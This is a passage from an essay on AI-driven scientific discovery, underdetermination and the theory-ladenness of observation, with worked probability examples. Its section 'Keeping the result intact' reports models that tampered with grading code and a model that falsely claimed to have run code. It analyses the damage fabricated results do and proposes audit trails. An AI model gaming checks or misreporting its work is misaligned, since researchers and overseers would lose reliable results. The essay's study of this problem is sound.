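Google DeepMind's GNoME shows how much a simulated check can do and what it can miss. The project used neural networks to find candidate crystals and judged them by their calculated energy. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the 2023 paper that announced the results, reports that the 2.2 million predicted structures were stable relative to the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials.

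Stability has a precise meaning here. Take two elements, A and B, and set the energy of each pure element to zero. Suppose that a known compound AB has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts per atom and that someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of

(2 × 0 + 2 × −0.40) / 4 = −0.20 electronvolts per atom

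If the calculation gives A₃B an energy of −0.23, the compound is stable by 0.03, because decomposing into A and AB would take energy. If it gives −0.17, A₃B would tend to decompose. The lowest energies that any compound or mixture can reach at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it.

The verdict can change when a new competitor is found. Suppose the new compound is A₂B, with an energy of −0.36. The atoms of A₃B could now form one atom of A and one unit of A₂B, with an average of −0.27, so a compound at −0.23 is no longer stable. This happened on a large scale within the project. When the hull was recalculated to include GNoME's own structures as well as the older entries, 381,000 of the 2.2 million, or about 17%, lay on it. They displaced at least 5,000 materials that two databases had listed as stable, and the GNoME researchers accept that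 future discoveries could displace theirs. Every step compares one calculated energy with another.

Cheetham and Seshadri, two chemists from the University of California, examined the proposals in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They welcomed the method but found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Bisht and colleagues summarise the critique as finding that the overwhelming majority of the proposals failed at least one of these criteria. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the chemists also rejected the word "materials" for the proposals.

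One recurring fault was in the positions of metal atoms. The calculation gives each atom a definite place, and many GNoME entries arrange two metals in an ordered pattern that Cheetham and Seshadri consider unlikely to occur in reality. In a furnace, the two metals may instead share the same sites at random. A crystal that appears new may therefore be an idealized, ordered version of a known disordered one.

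Thermodynamics explains why metals often mix at random instead of forming an ordered pattern. If two metals share a set of sites equally and at random, the mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 1,000 °C, that is about 0.076 electronvolts. If one atom in four occupies such a site, the free energy falls by 0.019 electronvolts per atom, enough to cancel a small energy advantage of the ordered pattern. A calculation of energy at absolute zero leaves this term out.

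The 736 structures that researchers had independently made show that GNoME's method can pick out compounds that exist, but not how often it does so. To estimate the success rate fairly, laboratories would have to draw structures at random from GNoME's list, try to make them and publish every outcome.

Later work has made novelty easier to check. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, published in 2025, describes a method for measuring how much two crystals differ in geometry. The method found close matches in a long-established database for all 43 compounds that A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had reported making. The match for one compound of yttrium, indium, gallium and oxygen was a known crystal with gallium in place of the indium. Two of the 43 were already in the database with the same composition. A close geometric match does not prove that two substances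 are identical, but the search takes seconds, so chemists can use it to learn that a compound may already be known before they spend weeks on it in the laboratory.

Researchers asked Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystals with a requested property, for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They then made one of its proposals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals. The prediction was roughly right about stiffness, but diffraction showed that the tantalum and chromium atoms shared their sites at random, where MatterGen had assigned them separate sites. Further calculations of the same kind would have repeated this error. Critics later argued that chemists had known the disordered compound for decades.

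### Proposals that laboratories tested

The best-known biological tests of 2025 used cultured cells or other substitutes for patients. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin, a group of language-model agents that search the literature, propose experiments and analyse the data. FutureHouse used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping the cells beneath the retina to clear debris, and it listed drugs that might do this. FutureHouse's scientists tested drugs on cultured retinal cells and gave Robin the data.

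One compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin then proposed more candidates, including ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor already prescribed for glaucoma in Japan. Ripasudil also increased the cells' uptake. In a follow-up experiment that Robin suggested, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of the cell was more active in treated cells, which may explain the effect.

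Robin's hypothesis could have failed at each stage, and the second round of proposals drew on the results of the first. But the experiments used cells in a dish. It would take a clinical trial to show whether ripasudil slows the loss of sight, and about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. Bisht and colleagues also point out that in this and similar projects people specified the problem, supplied the dataset and defined success.

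Researchers at Stanford asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents that generate and rank hypotheses, for ways to treat scarring of the liver. It suggested targeting three kinds of protein that regulate gene activity. The researchers tested drugs against each kind on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that imitate parts of the organ. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring, and the researchers published the failure as well as the successes. The result is encouraging, but three suggestions are too few to show much about the system's general accuracy. A method that is right only a third of the time would still get at least two out of three right in about a quarter of such trials.

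Another widely reported success of the AI co-scientist involved no new experiment. A group at Imperial College London had found, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by attaching themselves to the tails of different viruses. When the group asked the system how this DNA spreads, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. By source neutrality, the laboratory results support that hypothesis regardless of who proposes it. They are weaker evidence that the system can make discoveries, because it had access to an earlier paper by the same group about how such DNA uses viral tails.

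OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks came closer to testing the target itself. In February 2026 they reported that GPT-5 had designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins with machinery extracted from cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and returned the results to the model, which designed the next batch. The companies reported a cost per gram 40% below the previous best. People chose the goal, loaded the reagents and supervised the equipment.

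Picking the best of 36,000 measurements exaggerates success, because the top result probably reflects random error as well as a good mixture. If all the mixtures were equally productive and each measurement had a random error of 5%, the best one would still look about 20% more productive than average, and its cost per gram would seem about 17% lower. Random error could explain a 40% saving only if the measurements were much noisier, and measuring the best mixtures again would settle the matter. A more important limit is that the companies demonstrated the saving on one fluorescent protein, and a mixture that suits one protein may suit another badly.

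Bisht and colleagues find that few computed candidates for solid-state batteries have been physically tested. Researchers in any field rarely publish failed attempts, although these are useful. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 project in which chemists trained a model on their own unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model's recommended conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds succeeded more often than those chosen by experienced chemists.

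### Keeping the result intact

An experiment corrects a claim only if the recorded result is the one the instrument produced. When an AI scientist runs the analysis and writes the report, the result passes through the same system that proposed the claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models had raised their scores on research-engineering tasks by interfering with the code that timed or graded their work. In the same year, the research group Transluce found that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. These cases involved software, where an agent can often access both the experiment and its scoring. They do not show how often an agent in a physical laboratory would misreport a measurement.

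Even occasional fabrication does a lot of damage to the evidence. Take again the test that passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, where a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16. Suppose that with probability f the agent reports a pass whatever the test showed, and otherwise reports honestly. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass is then

[f + (1 − f) × 0.8] / [f + (1 − f) × 0.05]

| Chance of a fabricated pass (f) | Likelihood ratio of a reported pass |
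|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 5% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 |

A better experiment cannot make up for this, because even with an error-free test the ratio would be only 1/f, or 10 when f is 10%. Repeating the experiment with the same agent may not help either, because an agent that fabricated one result may fabricate the next for the same reason.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems can write plausible papers faster than people can evaluate them. Other researchers may then build on false results, and developers may train the next models on them. This is a forecast, but the paper notes that invented citations are already common enough that a major preprint server has publicised penalties. The paper favours AI scientists but recommends that agents that start physical experiments leave an audit trail and stop at certain points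 until a person approves the next step.

An audit trail protects the result only if the agent cannot edit it. A laboratory can have instruments write raw data directly to storage that the agent can read but not change, and use separate software to count the passes. It can also ask another group to repeat the test. If each of the two groups has an independent 10% chance of reporting a pass regardless of the result, two reported passes multiply the odds by about 32, compared with 256 if both groups always reported honestly.

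## When results do not settle which theory is true

A laboratory can measure its pellets honestly, protect the record from tampering and still not know what to conclude. This happens when premise 3 fails and the results do not distinguish a true hypothesis from its false rivals. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopping example. If someone spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each, the total rules out six oranges, but it does not show whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

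Experimental results can fail to settle which theory is true in two ways. In holist underdetermination, a failed prediction shows that some assumption is false but not which one. In contrastive underdetermination, the same evidence supports two or more rival theories. A chemist typically faces the first when a promising compound fails its test and the second when the compound passes.

### Which assumption to blame

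The French physicist Pierre Duhem set out the holist problem in the early 1900s. A hypothesis by itself implies nothing about an instrument's reading. Physicists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions about the sample, the instrument and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, at least one of these premises is false, but, as Duhem wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

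Duhem's best-known example concerns light. Newton and his followers thought that light was a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implied the opposite. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, which seemed to refute the particle theory. Duhem objected that the experiment counted against a whole system, including assumptions about how water acts on the particles. A physicist who wanted to keep the idea that light is made of particles could have changed those assumptions instead.

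In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. He thought that people test their beliefs only as a connected whole and can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others, if necessary by revising logic or claiming to have hallucinated. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, points out that this goes well beyond Duhem, who claimed only that scientists have more than one way to repair a system after a failed prediction. Even Duhem's weaker claim is a problem for premise 3.

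### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and questioned the auxiliary assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Each calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted.

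Mercury's orbit also did not match Newton's theory, because the point where it passes closest to the Sun moves slightly further each century than the theory predicts. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this one between Mercury and the Sun, and astronomers spent decades looking for it under the name Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and in 1915 Einstein explained the movement with general relativity, without an extra planet.

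Uranus and Mercury were both observed away from their predicted positions, and both times astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain it. Duhem hoped that scientists' "good sense" would tell them when to abandon a hypothesis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as little comfort, since the strategy that succeeded with Uranus failed with Mercury. Further observations distinguished the two cases, because an unseen planet is an auxiliary assumption that astronomers can test with a telescope.

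### How probability divides the blame

Bayes' rule shows how a failed prediction should affect each assumption. Suppose a hypothesis H has a prior of 0.6, an auxiliary assumption A has a prior of 0.9, and the two are independent before the test. Together they imply a prediction that fails, which rules out the case in which both are true. If the failure was equally probable in each of the three remaining cases, their probabilities keep the same proportions and are rescaled to add up to one.

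| Case | Before the test | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13 |
| H false, A true | 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.46 = 0.09 |

The probability of H falls from 0.6 to 0.13, while that of A falls only from 0.9 to 0.78. If the priors were swapped, H would end at 0.78 and A at 0.13. The same failure therefore counts mainly against whichever assumption the researcher trusted less.

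Astronomers looked for Neptune because they trusted Newton's theory more than the list of known planets. Someone who gave the theory a probability of 0.99 and the list of seven planets 0.7 would, after Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, give the theory 0.97 and the list 0.02. The search for Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, was reasonable on similar grounds, but in that case the error was in Newton's theory. Good reasoning from sensible priors can therefore still blame the wrong assumption.

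The assumption of equal probability also matters. Suppose that a false auxiliary always makes the prediction fail, but that the prediction would still come true 90% of the time if only the hypothesis were false. After a failure, the probability of H is then 0.44 and that of A is 0.26, so the auxiliary is now less probable than the hypothesis, although the priors have not changed. To judge which is more likely to be false, a researcher must know how probable the result would be under each kind of error.

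### A battery pellet that conducts badly

Suppose a simulation predicts that a new compound has a conductivity of 0.001 siemens per centimetre, so that a standard pellet of it should have a resistance of 100 ohms. A chemist measures 400 ohms, which corresponds to a quarter of the predicted conductivity. Let H be the hypothesis that ions move through the crystal as easily as the simulation implies. Let A be the assumption that the pellet is sound, meaning it is dense, contains only the intended compound and touches its electrodes properly. If the chemist's prior probabilities were 0.6 for H and 0.9 for A, the chemist should now give H a probability of 0.13.

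She can do better by testing A separately, using X-ray diffraction to look for foreign compounds and a microscope to look for pores. If an infallible inspection showed the pellet was sound, the probability of H would fall to zero. If it showed the pellet was faulty, the probability would return to 0.6, because under the equal-probability assumption a faulty pellet is equally likely to fail whether or not H is true.

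Real inspections are sometimes wrong. If this one detects 90% of faulty pellets and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, a rejection raises the probability of H from 0.13 to 0.50, and a clean report lowers it to about 0.02. The chemist would learn much more from either result than from measuring the same pellet again.

A different measurement can sometimes make an auxiliary assumption unnecessary. Chemists can often separate the resistance of the crystal grains from that of the boundaries between them by applying alternating current at many frequencies, because the two tend to respond at different frequencies. If the grains accounted for only 90 of the 400 ohms, ions would be moving through them about as easily as predicted, and the chemist would know to work on the boundaries. The mismatch may also come from the simulation, for instance if it models the forces between atoms poorly. Bisht and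 colleagues warn that an AI system rewarded only for agreement between simulation and experiment might miss the chance to correct the simulation.

Most experiments depend on many auxiliary assumptions. If there are ten, each with a prior probability of 0.98, the probability that all ten are true is 0.82. After a failed prediction, the probability that at least one is false rises from 0.18 to 0.36, but each assumption is still only about 4% likely to be false, so checking any single one looks not worth the trouble.

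The priors for auxiliary assumptions come largely from laboratory experience, which published papers often leave out. Bisht and colleagues mention some recipes for garnets, a family of electrolytes, that regularly produce unwanted compounds, a problem omitted from the published instructions. An AI scientist that learned only from the instructions might give A a prior of 0.98, while someone who had used the recipe would give it 0.9. The failure would then lower the probability of H to 0.03, and the system could reject a good compound when the recipe was at fault.

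Varying the auxiliary assumptions helps even when nobody can check them directly. A second laboratory could make the compound by another route, so that the two tests share only the hypothesis. If its assumptions also have a prior of 0.9 and are independent of the first laboratory's, a second failure reduces the probability of H from 0.13 to about 0.015.

### More than one theory fits

Duhem used the same example to raise the contrastive problem. Even if Foucault had disproved the particle theory, he would not have proved the wave theory, because light might have been something else. Two theories in physics rarely cover all the possibilities. The twentieth-century quantum theory of light matches neither theory that Foucault compared.

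Some rival theories will agree about every possible observation, and others agree only about the observations made so far. Carrier calls these cases "in-principle equivalence" and "temporary indistinguishability". The standard example of permanent underdetermination, due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, comes from Newton's own physics. Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest. Suppose instead that everything in it moves at a constant velocity v, so that an object at position x(t) is really at

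x(t) + vt

Adding the same constant velocity v to every object changes neither the distances between objects nor their accelerations. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation depend only on those, so no experiment could reveal the value of v. This kind of underdetermination is harmless because physicists can drop the claim about absolute motion without losing any predictions. Cosmology has harder cases, where some models of the universe differ in overall shape in ways that no observer could detect. Most philosophers of science doubt that such cases are common elsewhere.

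Carrier gives an example of rival accounts from ancient astronomy. The Sun appears to move faster along its yearly path in the northern winter than in summer, but astronomers believed heavenly motion had to be uniform. One model put the Earth away from the centre of the Sun's circle. Another kept the Earth at the centre and added a small second circle that the large one carried round. Around 200 BC Apollonius of Perge showed that both fit the observations.

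Adding displacements shows that both models always put the Sun in the same place. Let e be the fixed displacement from the Earth to the centre of the Sun's circle in the first model, and let R(t) be the Sun's displacement from that centre at time t. The first model puts the Sun at e + R(t). In the second model, the large circle contributes R(t) and the small one contributes e, which keeps pointing in the same direction, so the Sun is at R(t) + e.

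Watching the Sun's position could never have distinguished these models. But if the circles had been solid spheres, as many astronomers later believed, a traveller could have told the models apart by counting the spheres. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made the general point in 1991 that two theories that are indistinguishable today may not stay that way, because new instruments change what scientists can observe and new auxiliary assumptions change what a theory predicts. For example, the particle and wave theories of light both explained how mirrors and lenses work, but Foucault was later able to test between them by comparing the speed of light in air and water.

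Temporary underdetermination is the more important kind for laboratories. For example, a leak of electrons can make a poor ion conductor look good. A chemist who has thought of this possibility knows how to test for it, but until someone thinks of the rival explanation, nobody knows which experiment to run.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that there is usually a theory nobody has thought of that would fit the evidence at least as well as the accepted one. He calls such a theory an unconceived alternative. He sees this pattern in the history of mechanics, from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the physics of today. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the later theory, but nobody had yet conceived of it. General relativity, for example, had not occurred to anyone in 1800. Stanford infers that our best current theories probably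 have unconceived alternatives too.

The convergence theorems do not help, because they cover only the hypotheses somebody has listed. Suppose a chemist gives one mechanism of ion transport a probability of 0.5, a second mechanism 0.3, and "something else" the remaining 0.2. A long series of experiments then rules out the second mechanism. If nothing under "something else" could have produced the results, the probability of the first mechanism approaches 1. If an unconceived mechanism predicts every result equally well, that probability can never rise above 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. The chemist cannot tell which case applies, because she cannot work out what a theory she has not thought of would predict.

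Stanford accepts that history gives only fallible evidence for his conclusion. Modern scientists are far more numerous and have far better instruments than Newton's contemporaries, so they may overlook fewer possibilities. New theories also often keep much of what the old ones got right, and engineers still use Newton's laws to plan spacecraft flights. Philip Kitcher answers worries about undiscovered rival theories by asking to see one before he gives up a successful theory. That is sensible advice about what to believe today, but it doesn't cover how hard to look for rivals.

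### Compatible with the evidence is not supported by it

Some sociologists and philosophers concluded from Duhem and Quine that evidence settles very little, and that social interests determine what scientists believe. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replied that they had confused several relations between a theory and the evidence. A theory can be logically compatible with an observation, or even entail it, without explaining it or being supported by it.

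Suppose every pellet of a compound fails its conductivity test, but the chemist still insists that the compound conducts well. She can reconcile her claim with the measurements by giving up the assumptions that connect conductivity with resistance. But the claim then predicts nothing about resistance, so no measurement of resistance can support it. Laudan points out that she also loses everything else those assumptions helped to explain. She might find replacement assumptions that imply the readings she got, but nobody has proved that suitable ones always exist or that preferring them would be rational.

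Laudan also distinguishes two claims about rival theories. One is that every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. The other is that the evidence supports every rival as well as the theory itself, so that a flat Earth would be as well supported as a round one. He thinks the sweeping conclusions about science need the second claim, and that Quine gave no good argument for it.

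Laudan relies on rules of good reasoning to rule out unreasonable rival theories. The encyclopedia's entry defends Quine by noting that, for him, those rules are themselves beliefs that people could revise. This matters to a philosopher who wants to know what ultimately justifies the rules, but it makes little difference to two chemists who both accept probability theory, since they can agree that one explanation of a bad pellet is far better than another.

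Laudan's reply refutes the claim that anything goes, but it is not enough to defend premise 3. A single well-supported false rival is enough to mislead a laboratory, and Laudan leaves open whether every theory has one. His argument also covers only rivals that somebody has already proposed, not unconceived alternatives.

### Twelve models with similar ideas

If unconceived alternatives are common, the range of theories that researchers consider can matter as much as the quality of their experiments. A scientific community that depended on AI systems would be worse off if the systems all produced the same theories. Bisht and colleagues prompted 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI for new hypotheses, running each model ten times on each of 102 papers.

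To score how similar two hypotheses were, a separate program turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Hypotheses about different papers served as a baseline. The biology papers showed the same pattern as the materials papers.

| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same model asked again | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Hypotheses about different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

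The number of distinct ideas among ten hypotheses, which rose only from 2.9 to 3.6 for the materials papers when ten models replaced one, rose from 2.6 to 3.1 for the biology papers. The measure behind these figures starts from the 10 × 10 table of similarities. Dividing the table by ten gives ten eigenvalues λ, numbers that add up to one and show how far the hypotheses vary along separate lines. The effective number of ideas is

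exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The effective number is 1 for ten identical hypotheses and 10 for ten with no similarity. If every pair had the same similarity s, one eigenvalue would be (1 + 9s)/10 and the other nine would each be (1 − s)/10. Setting s to 0.72 and 0.64 gives effective numbers of 3.1 and 3.8, close to the published figures. The effective number is therefore largely the similarity scores in another form, not a second piece of evidence. Ten hypotheses about ten different materials papers scored 6.5, so 6.5 is a fairer ceiling than 10 for the 3.6.

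Several features of the test may have exaggerated the similarity between the models' hypotheses. The instructions told the models to base each hypothesis on a gap or open question identified in the paper, which steered them all towards the same gaps. Several of the models were small, and most of the others ran at a low reasoning setting for at least some of the papers. Similarity scores of this kind also depend heavily on subject matter, so two hypotheses that predict opposite effects of the same additive may look alike. Finally, the test compared the models only with one another, and ten materials scientists reading the same paper might also have produced only three or four distinct ideas.

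Bisht and colleagues suspect the cause is the stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers people prefer, because this favours familiar ideas. Their results fit that explanation, but the models also learned from much the same literature, which could be the cause instead. The researchers worry that AI systems asked for new battery electrolytes would keep returning to a few well-studied families, though the experiment did not test that directly.

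AI systems also judge scientific work similarly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had three AI systems assess individual points from reviews of scientific papers and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The AI systems agreed with one another on whether a point was significant at 0.83 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed with the experts at 0.43 to 0.55, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.44. Each AI system therefore agreed with a human expert about as well as another expert did. But the AI systems agreed so closely with one another that consulting all three gave little more than one opinion, while a second expert added a more independent one.

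### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

An AI system may also predict correctly without having found the right theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict each planet's next position, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

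Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Newton's law by training it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. When they repeated the procedure with a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

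The experiment shows that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task. The strange formulas do not show that it had five false theories of gravity, because a program that searches for formulas will return one for any set of numbers, including bad guesses.

The training data could not have singled out Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of their simulations, so every planet moved in a perfect ellipse. Johannes Kepler had described such orbits geometrically decades before Newton explained them with a force. Kepler's rules and Newton's law make identical predictions for these data, however many solar systems are included. Their predictions differ only on other questions, such as how a planet would move if a second large planet passed nearby.

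*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that what a model learns depends heavily on its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues supplied positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, a model given a long stretch of the planet's past positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did.

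A model that could see only the most recent positions learned to calculate gravitational forces. A standard approximation for short time steps shows why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet's acceleration depends only on its current position. A model without access to the rest of the orbit can still predict well if it computes that acceleration, which amounts to computing the force.

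Both models trained on the same kind of orbits, so the length of each model's memory, not the data, determined whether it learned Kepler's theory or Newton's. A prior can similarly decide between hypotheses that the evidence supports equally. Liu and colleagues could choose a good length because they already knew that the next step of an orbit depends only on the most recent ones. Someone studying an unknown material would not know whether its past affects its behavior, as it does in some materials, such as magnets.

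### When models agree

Other experiments suggest that scientific models tend towards the same theories. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a neural network, differing only in their random starting values, on simulated physical systems such as a pendulum and a weight on a spring. Each copy had to build a theory of motion by combining 172 candidate mathematical terms, though the copies were not AI scientists in the sense of systems that plan experiments. Among 50 copies trained on the same system, most arrived at strongly correlated calculations, though the terms they relied on varied a good deal.

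The theories changed as the researchers added systems. Physicists can describe the motion of a pendulum with the Hamiltonian, which is its total energy (kinetic plus potential), or with the Lagrangian, which is kinetic minus potential energy. On the simplest systems, more than 90% of the networks learned something like a Hamiltonian. On harder ones, most switched to something like a Lagrangian.

Fu and colleagues scored how well each description matched the networks' calculations, with 1 as a perfect match. For a spring obeying Einstein's special relativity, the Lagrangian scored 0.9999 and the Hamiltonian 0.9995, so the two were almost indistinguishable on this system. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, the Lagrangian scored 0.97 and the Hamiltonian 0.73. Some networks that had fitted the easy systems failed on the next one, and in a run of 1,000 networks, the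 share that had fitted every system so far shrank with each system added. A defender of premise 3 would hope that science works this way, with new evidence eliminating theories that earlier evidence could not distinguish.

There are reasons to be cautious about the agreement, however. In textbook mechanics, the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian describe the same motions, so switching between them is partly a change in how those motions are described. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates they supplied suit the Lagrangian better. The networks also shared a design, a dataset and a list of permitted terms.

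Evidence from more varied models would be stronger. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, one of the papers in Bisht and colleagues' materials set, compared nearly sixty models that take in molecules, crystals or proteins in different formats. Their internal representations of the same substances were similar, and for one class of models the similarity increased with accuracy. This makes it more plausible that the models had learned real features of matter. But when the structures were very unlike the training data, the models still agreed because nearly all of them failed in the same way, producing representations that carried little information.

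Agreement between models is evidence for a theory only to the extent that the models would have disagreed if the theory were false. Models with different designs and different training data meet this condition better than copies of one network. Even then, agreement does not rule out a theory that no one has thought of yet. Physicists across eighteenth-century Europe came to agree on Newton's mechanics for good reasons, but none of them had thought of relativity.

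### A larger pool of theories

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill wrote that for any set of facts there are probably a thousand more possible hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because nothing in human experience resembles them. An AI system might have different limits. A program that searches through combinations of mathematical terms need not favor the ones that physicists find natural, and a language model can connect two fields whose researchers never read each other's work. Despite their doubts, Bisht and colleagues accept that language models can make such connections, and they think capable AI scientists could take on long, risky projects that people avoid to protect their careers.

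Whether AI systems widen the pool of theories depends on how people build and use them. Bisht and colleagues suggest training models to reproduce the full spread of expert opinion rather than the consensus. They would also use their proposed public register to reward models for departing from what others have already suggested. Neither proposal guarantees good theories, since an original theory can still be wrong, but each new theory that makes a different prediction gives a laboratory something to test.

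Liu and colleagues got two theories from one kind of orbit data by changing how much of the past a model could use. A laboratory could similarly train models with deliberately different designs on its results, then look for an experiment on which their predictions disagree. For the Keplerian and Newtonian models, the experiment would be to add a second heavy planet and check whether the first one leaves its ellipse.

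## How results are read

Even if a laboratory takes a reading for which two theories predict different values, somebody can still misread the result and accept the wrong theory. Premise 4 fails in that case. Instruments produce lengths, voltages and counts, and people or software need theory to turn these into claims about a patient or a compound.

### What a thermometer assumes

A nurse who reads 39 °C on a mercury thermometer has seen a column of mercury reach a mark. To conclude that her patient has a fever, she relies on assumptions she may never have thought about, such as that mercury expands by a known amount when it warms and that the thermometer stayed in place long enough. Philosophers call this dependence of observations and data on theoretical assumptions "theory-ladenness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all observations are theory-laden in this way.

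Theory can also affect what people notice. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington used flashes of light to study drops hitting a hard surface, and he drew neat, symmetrical splashes. When he began photographing the splashes in 1894, he saw that they were irregular. He rechecked his old drawings and found he had recorded some lopsided splashes but dismissed them as accidents.

Another problem is that people with different theories can describe the same result in different terms. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. He tested gases by mixing them with nitric oxide over water, and he took the change in water level as a measure of phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier came to think the same change measured oxygen. Both men still reported the same water levels, so they shared a description of the result that neither theory put in doubt.

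The assumptions built into an instrument are harder to set aside. A brain scanner applies magnetic pulses and records the radio signals that come back. Software estimates blood oxygen from those signals, estimates brain activity from the oxygen, and displays the result as a coloured picture. Examining the picture more closely would not reveal a mistake in any of these steps.

### Theory-laden but not circular

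A reading that depends on a theory can still count against that theory. When Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on drops of oil, he assumed that charge comes in equal units. That assumption shaped his measurements and how he described them, but his experiment could still have produced charges with no common unit.

A test is circular when the reading assumes the hypothesis under test in a way that guarantees a favourable result. Suppose someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether mercury expands evenly as it warms. The maker marked the height of the column in melting ice, h₀, and in boiling water, h₁₀₀, and divided the distance between them into 100 equal parts. A column of height h therefore gives the temperature

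T = 100 × (h − h₀) / (h₁₀₀ − h₀)

If an experimenter calculates temperature from the height of a mercury column with a linear formula, a graph of height against that temperature will be a straight line however mercury behaves. Testing whether mercury expands evenly requires a thermometer that works in another way, such as one based on the pressure of a gas. Using that thermometer also involves assumptions, but they do not guarantee a straight line.

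Circularity can be hard to avoid in modern physics. Colliding black holes send out ripples in space called gravitational waves, and physicists infer the masses of the black holes by fitting models based on general relativity to a detector's signal. Citing the inferred black holes as evidence that the models are right would be circular, so physicists look for ways the models could still fail. They subtract the best-fitting signal from the data and check that only noise remains, and they check whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal imply the same masses.

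### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a related problem in *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that his large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, they needed to know which detectors worked. But a working detector is one that gives the correct result, and the correct result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, which only a working detector could show. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that physicists ended the dispute partly through social judgements about whom to believe, not through evidence and logic alone.

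Millikan's notebooks contain a small example of circular reasoning, in which he judged his apparatus by whether it gave the expected answer. In April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop, apparently satisfied that the apparatus was working. After calculating an unusual value for the charge, he wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out without explanation.

The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin replied that experimenters have other ways to judge an instrument. One is calibration, which means giving the instrument a known signal and checking its response. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that the detectors registered them. Weber had also reported that his detector and another laboratory's responded at the same moments, but his critics found that the two laboratories had recorded their times in different time zones, so the matching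 events were about four hours apart.

Collins objected, correctly, that calibration assumes an artificial pulse affects the bar much as a real wave would. Weber argued that his way of analysing the data suited real waves better, but some critics then also analysed their own data his way and still found nothing. Franklin has the stronger argument, because the regress is inescapable only if the disputed result is the only check on the instrument. The physicists could examine the pulses, the clocks and the methods of analysis without first knowing whether the waves were there.

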